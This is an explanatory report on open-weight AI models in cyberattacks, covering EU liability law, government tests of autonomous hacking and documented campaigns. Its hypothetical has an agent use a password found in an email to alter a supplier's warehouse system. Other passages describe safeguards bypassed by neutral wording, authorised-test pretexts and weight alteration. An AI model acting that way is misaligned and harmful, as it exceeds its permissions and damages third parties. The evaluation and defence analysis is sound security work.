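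The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer's harness is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the harness into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including the harness. It is less clear whether the exemption covers weights that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid service. The AI Act's exemption allows optional paid services, so the same release might be open source under the AI Act and commercial under the directive.

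Courts may also have to decide whether weights on their own are a product. The directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the source code of a program. Weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it into other software, so they could be classed as either information or a product. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a business can't use the directive to claim for a server that an agent damages.

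### One intrusion, from download to lawsuit

Suppose a furniture manufacturer in the EU downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it for a few hours on its old purchase orders, and gives it a shell, a mailbox and unrestricted internet access. An employee asks the agent to find out why a shipment is late. The agent finds a supplier's administrator password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's warehouse system and changes the delivery schedule. The supplier loses two days of deliveries and pays specialists to restore its records.

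The supplier has the best claim against the manufacturer. Their contract may restrict how each side uses the other's accounts, so the supplier may not need to prove carelessness. If it sues for negligence, the supplier could point out that security agencies had publicly advised companies to limit what agents can reach, and that the manufacturer left its network open. The manufacturer also didn't retest the model after fine-tuning it, which might have weakened its safeguards. The manufacturer would reply that nobody has established how tightly a furniture company must contain an agent to protect its suppliers. It could also argue that the supplier should not have emailed an administrator password, which might reduce the damages. Some legal systems restrict claims for purely financial losses, so the supplier might recover the cost of restoring its records but not its lost sales.

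The AI Act would add little to the supplier's case. The fine-tuning was far too small to make the manufacturer a provider of the model, and tracking shipments is not normally a high-risk use. Even if the agent's emails lacked the required disclosure, the omission did not cause the loss.

The employee asked an innocent question and probably committed no offence. That changes if the harness displayed a request to log in with the supplier's password and the employee approved it, knowing the company had no permission. It is less clear whether an employee who approved the request without reading it would have committed an offence, because carelessness is not the same as intent.

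A claim against the model's developer would be difficult. The supplier would have to show that the developer owed a duty to a company it had never dealt with, and that a fault in the model caused the loss despite the manufacturer's fine-tuning and network settings. Its case would be stronger if the developer's tests had shown the model using passwords it came across, and the developer had released it without a warning. If the developer is American, a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fails because that law excludes claims for negligently designed software. No court appears to have ruled on a developer's liability for an intrusion by a modified open-weight agent.

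If the model carries systemic risk, its developer should have assessed the danger of such intrusions before release. The developer may also have to report this intrusion if it finds out. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, as reportable incidents, but does not explain whether this covers an attack by a copy that someone else modified. The Act does not oblige the manufacturer to tell the developer, because this is not a high-risk system. Only companies that build on a model have the formal right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, so the manufacturer might have that right, but the supplier does not.

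Suppose the manufacturer had instead downloaded, from a pseudonymous account, a version altered to remove its refusals. The original developer could blame the person who altered it, who may be impossible to identify. The manufacturer would be in a worse position because it chose a model whose safeguards had been deliberately removed.

If the agent destroyed a private customer's drawings for a new kitchen, that customer of the supplier could claim against the developer under the Product Liability Directive, provided the release was commercial, defective and made after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer might also be liable, since the directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer.

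All these claims depend on what the agent did and why, and most of that evidence is on the manufacturer's computers. The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. If the manufacturer kept no logs, the supplier's records may show that someone logged in with its password, but not whether an employee told the agent to do it.

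## June and July 2026: government tests of open models as autonomous attackers

The agent in the furniture manufacturer's case got into the supplier's system with a password it found in an old email, but a more capable agent might not need one. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published three assessments of how well open-weight models can break into computer systems on their own. The assessments covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

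### What the tests measure

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a software flaw they can use, and then build an exploit, the program or input that uses the flaw. These are separate abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* uses about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a test of this kind. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repaired it, which is a good clue to where the flaw is, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 possible achievements that the model reaches across all the tasks. These achievements range from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets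 an attacker run any command on the target, so a model can score well above zero without taking control of a machine.

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained tests of particular skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades them by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Of the 70 tasks it used to compare open and closed models, 18 require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten.

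A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack, which tests whether it can keep to a plan and recover from mistakes over a long period. AISI's "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. Testers record how many steps the model completes on average and how many of its runs reach the end. The later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. The average can therefore overstate a model's progress, since a model that stops at step 16 has done less than half the work.

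### Four to seven months behind

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published on 17 July, gives AISI's first public estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at every narrow task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then found closed models with about the same success rate as each open model and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

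The gaps were larger on "The Last Ones", where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. On this test DeepSeek was more than seven months behind the best closed models, so AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job.

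AISI had estimated from internal tests that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. The lag has probably shortened, but the newer estimate is based on two models, and DeepSeek's result on the range would not have been unusual in 2025.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much more a closed model can do. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the institute measured ability by the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. By its February estimate, that length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend holds, a closed model that is *m* months ahead can handle tasks

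2^(*m*/4.7)

times as long, which is about 1.8 times for a lead of four months and 2.8 times for seven. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that AISI tested in April 2026, did much better than the trend predicted. If open models are still four months behind after such a jump, the difference in ability is larger than it was before.

AISI estimated the age of the closed models that the best open model could equal in June, but warned that this estimate is "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the closed models' jump. The closed models it matched with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all dated from February or earlier, so the study couldn't establish how long open models would need to equal the best closed models of April.

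Open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Because a cheap attempt is of little use if the model always stalls, AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so it may have paid different prices.

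CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 by another method. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It combined several benchmarks with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts the results to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model with an even chance at a task would, with 400 more points, succeed about 91% of the time. On this scale GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which again makes the lag four months.

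The individual scores show how much the closed models had improved since February. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It solved 39.3% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, while the same three closed models solved between 48.4% and 70.5%.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The two governments tested it between those dates and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, which gave governments and companies a few days' notice of what the public would be able to download. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores from the agencies' charts.

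| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench is three points higher here than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points between models may mean little. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models is far too large for this variation to explain.

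The single complete run is the most worrying result. The agencies concluded from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Ten runs are too few to establish how often it would succeed. A model that really completes the range 30% of the time would finish at most one run in ten with a probability of

0.7^10 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 15%.

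Kimi K3 could therefore be about as reliable as the first version of Mythos Preview, which completed three of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 60% would have only about a 0.2% chance of doing as poorly as Kimi K3 did, so Kimi K3 was almost certainly less reliable than the best closed models of July.

The agencies did not estimate a lag in months for Kimi K3. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to repeat its lag study with Kimi K3 after the weights were released.

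The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than on these tests. If Moonshot AI trained the model on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as a US official alleges, those answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is speculation, and the results could also mean that Moonshot AI put less effort into hacking. In either case, a developer could correct the weakness by training a model specifically for hacking.

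Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results on CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks with several stages, and on FrontierCyber, where a model searches for new vulnerabilities in real software. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model for which Irregular could verify a complete solution on CyScenarioBench, but it solved nothing on FrontierCyber. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing on either benchmark. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often completed the early stages of an attack but couldn't finish it.

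Irregular thinks the remaining gap between open and closed models is less in knowledge of hacking than in reliability over long runs. AISI's results fit this view, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models on short tasks than on the range. As with gpt-oss, general improvements to agents could therefore narrow the gap without further training in hacking.

### Few refusals

Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a narrow task, usually analysing a compiled program, but complied after AISI asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network.

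Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended on how the testers described the work. CAISI sent it 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. It then worked on ten ExploitBench tasks, for up to 300 messages each, without refusing. Those tasks involve building a working exploit but don't mention a victim. An attacker can describe his work in the same neutral way, so the refusals would mostly stop people who state a malicious purpose. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove the refusals by altering the weights, which CAISI did not do.

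The non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with the publicly available versions of closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on TechCrunch's account, reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused no offensive tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

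His point changes what the lag means. It measures how long open models take to reach a given ability, but it is a poor guide to which model is most useful to an attacker on a particular day. AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their system safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Few attackers can get a closed model without those safeguards, so a criminal has to choose between a stronger model that often refuses and may get him reported, and a weaker one that does the work. For him, GLM-5.2 may have been the best tool available in June, even though it was four months behind.

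CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with prompt injections in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI tailored attacks to the model, it resisted them for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as the closed US models.

### What the test conditions leave out

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. In "The Last Ones", nobody watches the network, no defensive software interferes, and the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. An agent can try a hundred passwords in a minute without consequence, whereas a company's security team might cut off its access. The range's designers also included an attack path that works from beginning to end. A real attacker would also have to get into the network before starting the 32 steps.

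The initial access is the less reassuring of these differences, because an attacker can get it with a stolen password or by deceiving an employee, and a person can do this before handing over to the agent. The lack of defenders makes the results a poor guide to attacks on a bank, but the range is more realistic for the many small firms that have nobody watching their network.

AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not adjust its harness or instructions to suit them. The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task also lowers the scores of both open and closed models, and AISI has found that recent models gain the most from a higher limit. When AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, it matched the open models with the same closed ones as before. The estimated lag on narrow tasks therefore doesn't seem to depend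 much on the limit.

None of these tests measured how much an open model helps a person who is directing it. A human expert could get a stalled agent past a difficult step, so Kimi K3's average of 17 steps may underestimate what an expert and the model could do together. Closed models' averages may be underestimates for the same reason.

### Whether open models matched the April jump

Closed models first completed "The Last Ones" in April 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, they should have reached the closed models' April level between August and November. By early December the results were mixed.

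| Achievement | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| First solution on CyScenarioBench | Early 2026 | Kimi K3, by August 2026 |
| First complete run of "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Mythos Preview's success rate for full exploits on ExploitBench | April 2026 | Nearly matched by GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| "The Last Ones" in at least six of ten runs | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | None reported |
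| "Zero Energy", a hardened range | GPT-6 Astra, reported December 2026 | None reported |

The strongest evidence that open models caught up comes from GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because it could find and exploit flaws. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench and got complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. With samples of this size, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had produced no complete exploits in the government tests a few weeks earlier.

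Z.ai's own figures support the same conclusion. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench. That is close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the conditions may have differed. Z.ai and Anthropic both had an interest in a high score, Z.ai because it was promoting its model and Anthropic because it was warning that the model was dangerous. NIST, which includes CAISI, had less reason to exaggerate. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

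Open models took about four months to repeat most of the April jump in building exploits. They still trailed newer closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, for which Z.ai reported a score of 78.0% on ExploitBench.

In October Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios on CyScenarioBench at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in separate assessments with somewhat different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12. No open model is known to have completed "The Last Ones" more than once in ten runs. This may be because nobody has published such a test of GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence that the model would fail.

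Irregular also found a problem with tests that use public software. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used code it had memorized in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original program can identify what has changed. Closed models do this too, so it need not distort comparisons between open and closed models. But scores on familiar software don't reliably predict what a model would find in a company's private code. ExploitBench might have a similar weakness, since its 41 vulnerabilities are public and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them.

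A test with newly written programs suggests that open models do not lag behind closed ones in some kinds of work. The Israeli security company A Security generated web applications with 14 flaws each and tried seven models in its own harness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. The best of five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI also found 86%. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. The comparison included no Anthropic model, and A Security sells the system it used for the tests. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned target more often than the others, on at least 4.5% of assignments, which would worry a company testing its own website more than it would an attacker.

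On 1 December AISI reported that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a harder target, "Zero Energy", a cyber range with up-to-date protections and no deliberate attack path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

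This range is closer to a real company than "The Last Ones", but nobody was monitoring it either. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, one could complete a range like this between January and April 2027. The results on long attacks suggest that it will take longer, but the results on exploits don't.

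### How much time defenders get

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Once a closed model can find and exploit a new class of flaws, software makers with access to it can search their own products and publish patches before an open model gives everyone the same ability. Their customers then have to install them. A hospital that updates its systems every three months would do so once or twice during a lag of four to seven months, but equipment it replaces every ten years would remain unchanged.

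Many defenders will have less time than that. The period starts when a closed model is ready, but most companies could not use Anthropic's Mythos models to check their own software, because Anthropic feared misuse and restricted access. They depended on the few companies that could. A developer may also publish an open model sooner than expected. Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the time an ordinary company takes to update its computers.

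The lag also does little to protect an organisation whose defences today's open models can already defeat, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the target. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten against small, poorly defended networks, an attacker with access to 22 such networks has about a 90% chance of taking over at least one. There are thousands of small firms to choose from, and a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker if nobody is monitoring the network.

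Firms of this kind have the most to gain from ordinary precautions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to put basic protections in place and to use AI in their own defence, and AISI repeated this advice in its lag study. Updates, access controls and having someone respond to alarms all help, whichever model the attacker uses. "The Last Ones" had nobody responding to alarms, so it can't show how much a response would have affected Kimi K3's one successful run. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, which would let it measure this.

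## 2025 to November 2026: recorded attacks, and defence, with open models

The government tests measured what open models can do when somebody directs them at a simulated network. It is harder to establish what people have done with them on real networks. The first widely reported example turned out to be a university experiment.

### PromptLock and LameHug

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it described as the first known ransomware to use AI. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. PromptLock sent prompts through Ollama to gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published three weeks earlier. It then ran the scripts the model wrote, which searched for, copied and encrypted files.

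ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and had not seen anyone use it in an attack. Researchers at New York University soon identified it as their own prototype, which they had uploaded during testing. It showed that a small open model can write the working parts of ransomware, although people had written the requests to the model in advance. A real attacker would also have had to get the program onto the victim's computer and keep the model running somewhere the program could reach.

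By then, attackers had sent a simpler program of this kind to real targets. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware emailed to Ukrainian officials from a hijacked account. LameHug sent fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. These commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents. CERT-UA attributed LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

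LameHug was not an agent, because its model did not receive the results of the commands it generated and so could not select a next step. The attackers used the model through Hugging Face's online service instead of hosting it themselves, so Hugging Face could have cut off their access even though the model was open.

### Experienced hackers and DeepSeek

Some hackers use open models only for parts of their work. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from groups it links to the Chinese government. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg report, describes three of these groups. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, and Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. The report doesn't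 specify where the models ran. TeamT5 describes experienced hackers who give the model routine tasks and direct the rest of the operation themselves.

TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began to work this way. The increase may have other causes, such as more staff or more assignments, and the firm could not always identify which model a group had used. The logs are stronger evidence that hackers use DeepSeek than that it caused the increase.

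Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". It is also cheap to run. Kimi K3 did better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the government tests, but TeamT5 had yet to record an incident involving it and believed that hackers found it too expensive. The most capable open model is therefore not necessarily the one attackers use most.

The safeguards on closed models make misuse harder, but some of the same kinds of attacker get past them. According to the security firm TeamT5, a group called Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a small company selling hacking software had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, for help with a program to decrypt an employee's stored messages.

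Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) also relays a WIRED report on findings by CrowdStrike, an American security company, about four hacking groups that used Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August 2026. The groups often got around the models' safeguards by presenting their attacks as authorised security tests.

### Three campaigns with one harness

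In October 2026, security companies described three campaigns that used ARTEX, a harness built for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX gives a model a command shell, a shared record of its findings, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. It can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI or to any service with a compatible interface, so traces of ARTEX on a network don't show whether the attacker used an open model.

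One campaign involved a closed model. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes data theft from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China with no confirmed connection to the state. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers found records of Claude Code sessions in folders the attacker had left open to the internet.

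Microsoft attributed another campaign to a China-aligned group it calls Storm-0940. The campaign compromised the software company ConnectWise's cloud backup service. In several cases, the group gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. iTnews does not identify the model.

CrowdStrike described the third and largest campaign on 29 October. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group CrowdStrike links to China, and names the models as "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". CrowdStrike could not identify the second model. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single server running ARTEX directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

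CrowdStrike has unusually detailed knowledge of the group's methods because the server intermittently exposed its tools, target files and transcripts to the internet. A person chose the targets, set the goals and intervened at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The agents selected the commands and tried several approaches at once, switching when one failed. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file of authentication keys from 2022 that the organisation had probably never replaced. The agent used the keys to read mailboxes (Help Net Security, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026).

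CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a program that gave them continued access. It also saw them try passwords at at least 12 others. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a total of about 140 compromised organisations, based on CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70% of the targets had suffered an intrusion. That estimate includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, so 140 may be too high, and nine is the safer figure for proven intrusions.

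According to Bot Mutiny, no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings by early November. CrowdStrike also sells software that detects such attacks. But the transcripts are direct evidence of the model used and the operator's role, and CrowdStrike admitted that it could not identify the second model. Its attribution to Vapor Panda is harder for outsiders to check.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. More commands do not mean proportionally more progress. Google's security company Mandiant observed that ARTEX generates hundreds of log entries through trial and error and leaves its own name in files and accounts. These traces would make it easy to notice on a monitored network. The operators seem to have known this, because they told the agents to look for Windows computers without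 CrowdStrike's detection software.

The main gain may be that a small team can attack more targets. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that a single operator can probably attack more targets at once, with more techniques, than is feasible by hand.

### Did Vapor Panda host its own model?

Public accounts of the campaign do not establish where the model ran. Anyone can download the weights DeepSeek publishes, so the group could have run the model on its own hardware or a rented machine. It could also have bought access from DeepSeek or used another company that hosts the model.

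CrowdStrike's phrase "another commercial LLM" suggests a paid service, since it puts DeepSeek in the same category as the second model. The company also expects Chinese groups to keep pairing ARTEX with "commercially available LLMs". Neither phrase proves this, because a commercial model can also have downloadable weights.

The cost also gives the group little reason to host the model itself. In one intrusion the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At DeepSeek's advertised prices, AISI had estimated $1.19 for a test run of up to 100 million tokens with V4-Pro. At the same rate, Vapor Panda's intrusion would have cost

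14 × $1.19 ≈ $17.

The group may have used a different DeepSeek model, and its mix of new, repeated and generated text could have made the bill several times higher. But the bill would still be tiny compared with the cost of the hardware needed to run a large model. Privacy is a better reason to self-host, although a group working in China's interests might worry less about records held by a Chinese company than by an American one.

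The missing detail matters because, if a hosting company ran the model, it could have seen the agents' prompts and closed the account. The campaign is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but weak evidence that they needed to download the weights.

Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg write that open-weight models attract hackers because they can run the models locally and change their settings. That is plausible, but nobody has shown publicly that Vapor Panda did either.

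A smaller campaign that the security company Kaspersky described on 2 November may be a clearer case of self-hosting. Attackers used another open-source harness, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. Help Net Security reports that the language model ran on the attackers' own server. If so, the model was almost certainly downloaded, but the report doesn't name it and may mean only that the harness ran on that server and sent requests to a model elsewhere.

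The attackers in this campaign did more of the early work themselves. They broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then left the network alone for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its access and examined the computer within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. The attackers gained control of the network's administrator accounts three to four days after introducing the agent. Kaspersky did not attribute the campaign to a known group, but the language of the scripts and the hours of activity suggested a Chinese-speaking operator.

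### How much the agents did alone

A September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group that finds and reports security flaws, may have involved less human direction. Bot Mutiny, relying on press coverage, reports that DIVD attributed the attack to an autonomous agent using ARTEX. The agent reportedly went from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes, using two previously unknown flaws, and generated more than 450,000 requests. The account does not name the model or its host.

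Rohit Nambiar, a researcher at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in October that his team had no evidence of attacks with no human involvement. His statement may be compatible with DIVD's. DIVD could have seen an agent carry out the whole technical attack, while Nambiar's standard would also require that nobody chose the target or started the agent. Speed is poor evidence of whether a human was involved, because someone who gives an agent a target and a goal may not need to intervene during a 12-minute attack.

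Nambiar also said the activity his team had studied was the work of unsophisticated attackers testing what would happen. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies continued to circulate. Google had seen several groups use it since late August, including some that extort money.

### Why the public record favours closed models

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, judged that most documented criminal activity had so far used closed models. Its examples include Anthropic's analysis of how models were used to write malware and steal passwords, and OpenAI's disruption of a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT. The campaigns that became public in October do not contradict this judgement, because Vapor Panda is an espionage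 group, while the commentary was about criminals, and the attacker in South Korea used Claude, a closed model.

But the companies that run closed models can record what their customers ask, and some of them look for misuse and publish what they find. A criminal who downloads a model and runs it on a private machine leaves no such record with a provider. Public reports would therefore contain more closed-model cases even if criminals used both kinds equally often. This is an observation bias, which arises when some events are more likely than others to come to an observer's attention. In terms of expected numbers of cases,

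documented closed / documented open = (actual closed / actual open) × (*c* / *o*),

where *c* is the chance that somebody documents an attack with a closed model, and *o* is the same chance for an open model. Suppose criminals carry out 500 attacks with each kind, and that 20% of the closed-model attacks and 4% of the open-model attacks become public. These percentages are invented. The record would then contain 100 closed-model cases and 20 open-model cases, so 83% of the documented attacks would involve closed models, although criminals used the two equally. Nobody has measured *c* or *o*, so the actual ratio is unknown.

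A company that hosts an open model such as DeepSeek could watch for attacks and other misuse, as Anthropic or OpenAI could with their own models. The public evidence will include what it sees only if the company keeps records, examines them and publishes the results. For hosted models, *c* and *o* therefore depend as much on these practices as on whether the weights are public.

Victims' records do little to correct the bias, because they show the attacker's commands but usually not which model generated them. Kaspersky notes that an intrusion follows the familiar steps on the compromised computer, while all the AI processing happens on the attacker's side. Investigators can generally identify the model only from something the attacker left behind.

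| Case | Model | Where it ran | How investigators could identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder (open) | Hugging Face's online service | The program contained its name |
| PromptLock prototype, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b (open) | An Ollama server | The program contained its name |
| Groups TeamT5 studied, reported 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek (open), sometimes uncertain; one group used Claude Code (closed) | Not reported for DeepSeek | TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs |
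| Attack on a Western think tank, reported 2026 | ChatGPT (closed) | OpenAI's service | Hackers left screenshots on a public drive |
| South Korean finance, reported October 2026 | Claude (closed) | A provider's service | The attacker left session records exposed |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek (open) and an unidentified commercial model | Not reported | The attackers' server exposed transcripts |
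| African and Latin American education, reported November 2026 | Not named | Possibly the attackers' server | No public identification |

The cases come from attackers' own files, so the sample does not depend on providers reporting misuse, and it includes both open and closed models. But it is small and heavily weighted toward Chinese-speaking attackers. It also favours careless attackers, because a group that ran a downloaded model on a well-secured private server might never appear in it.

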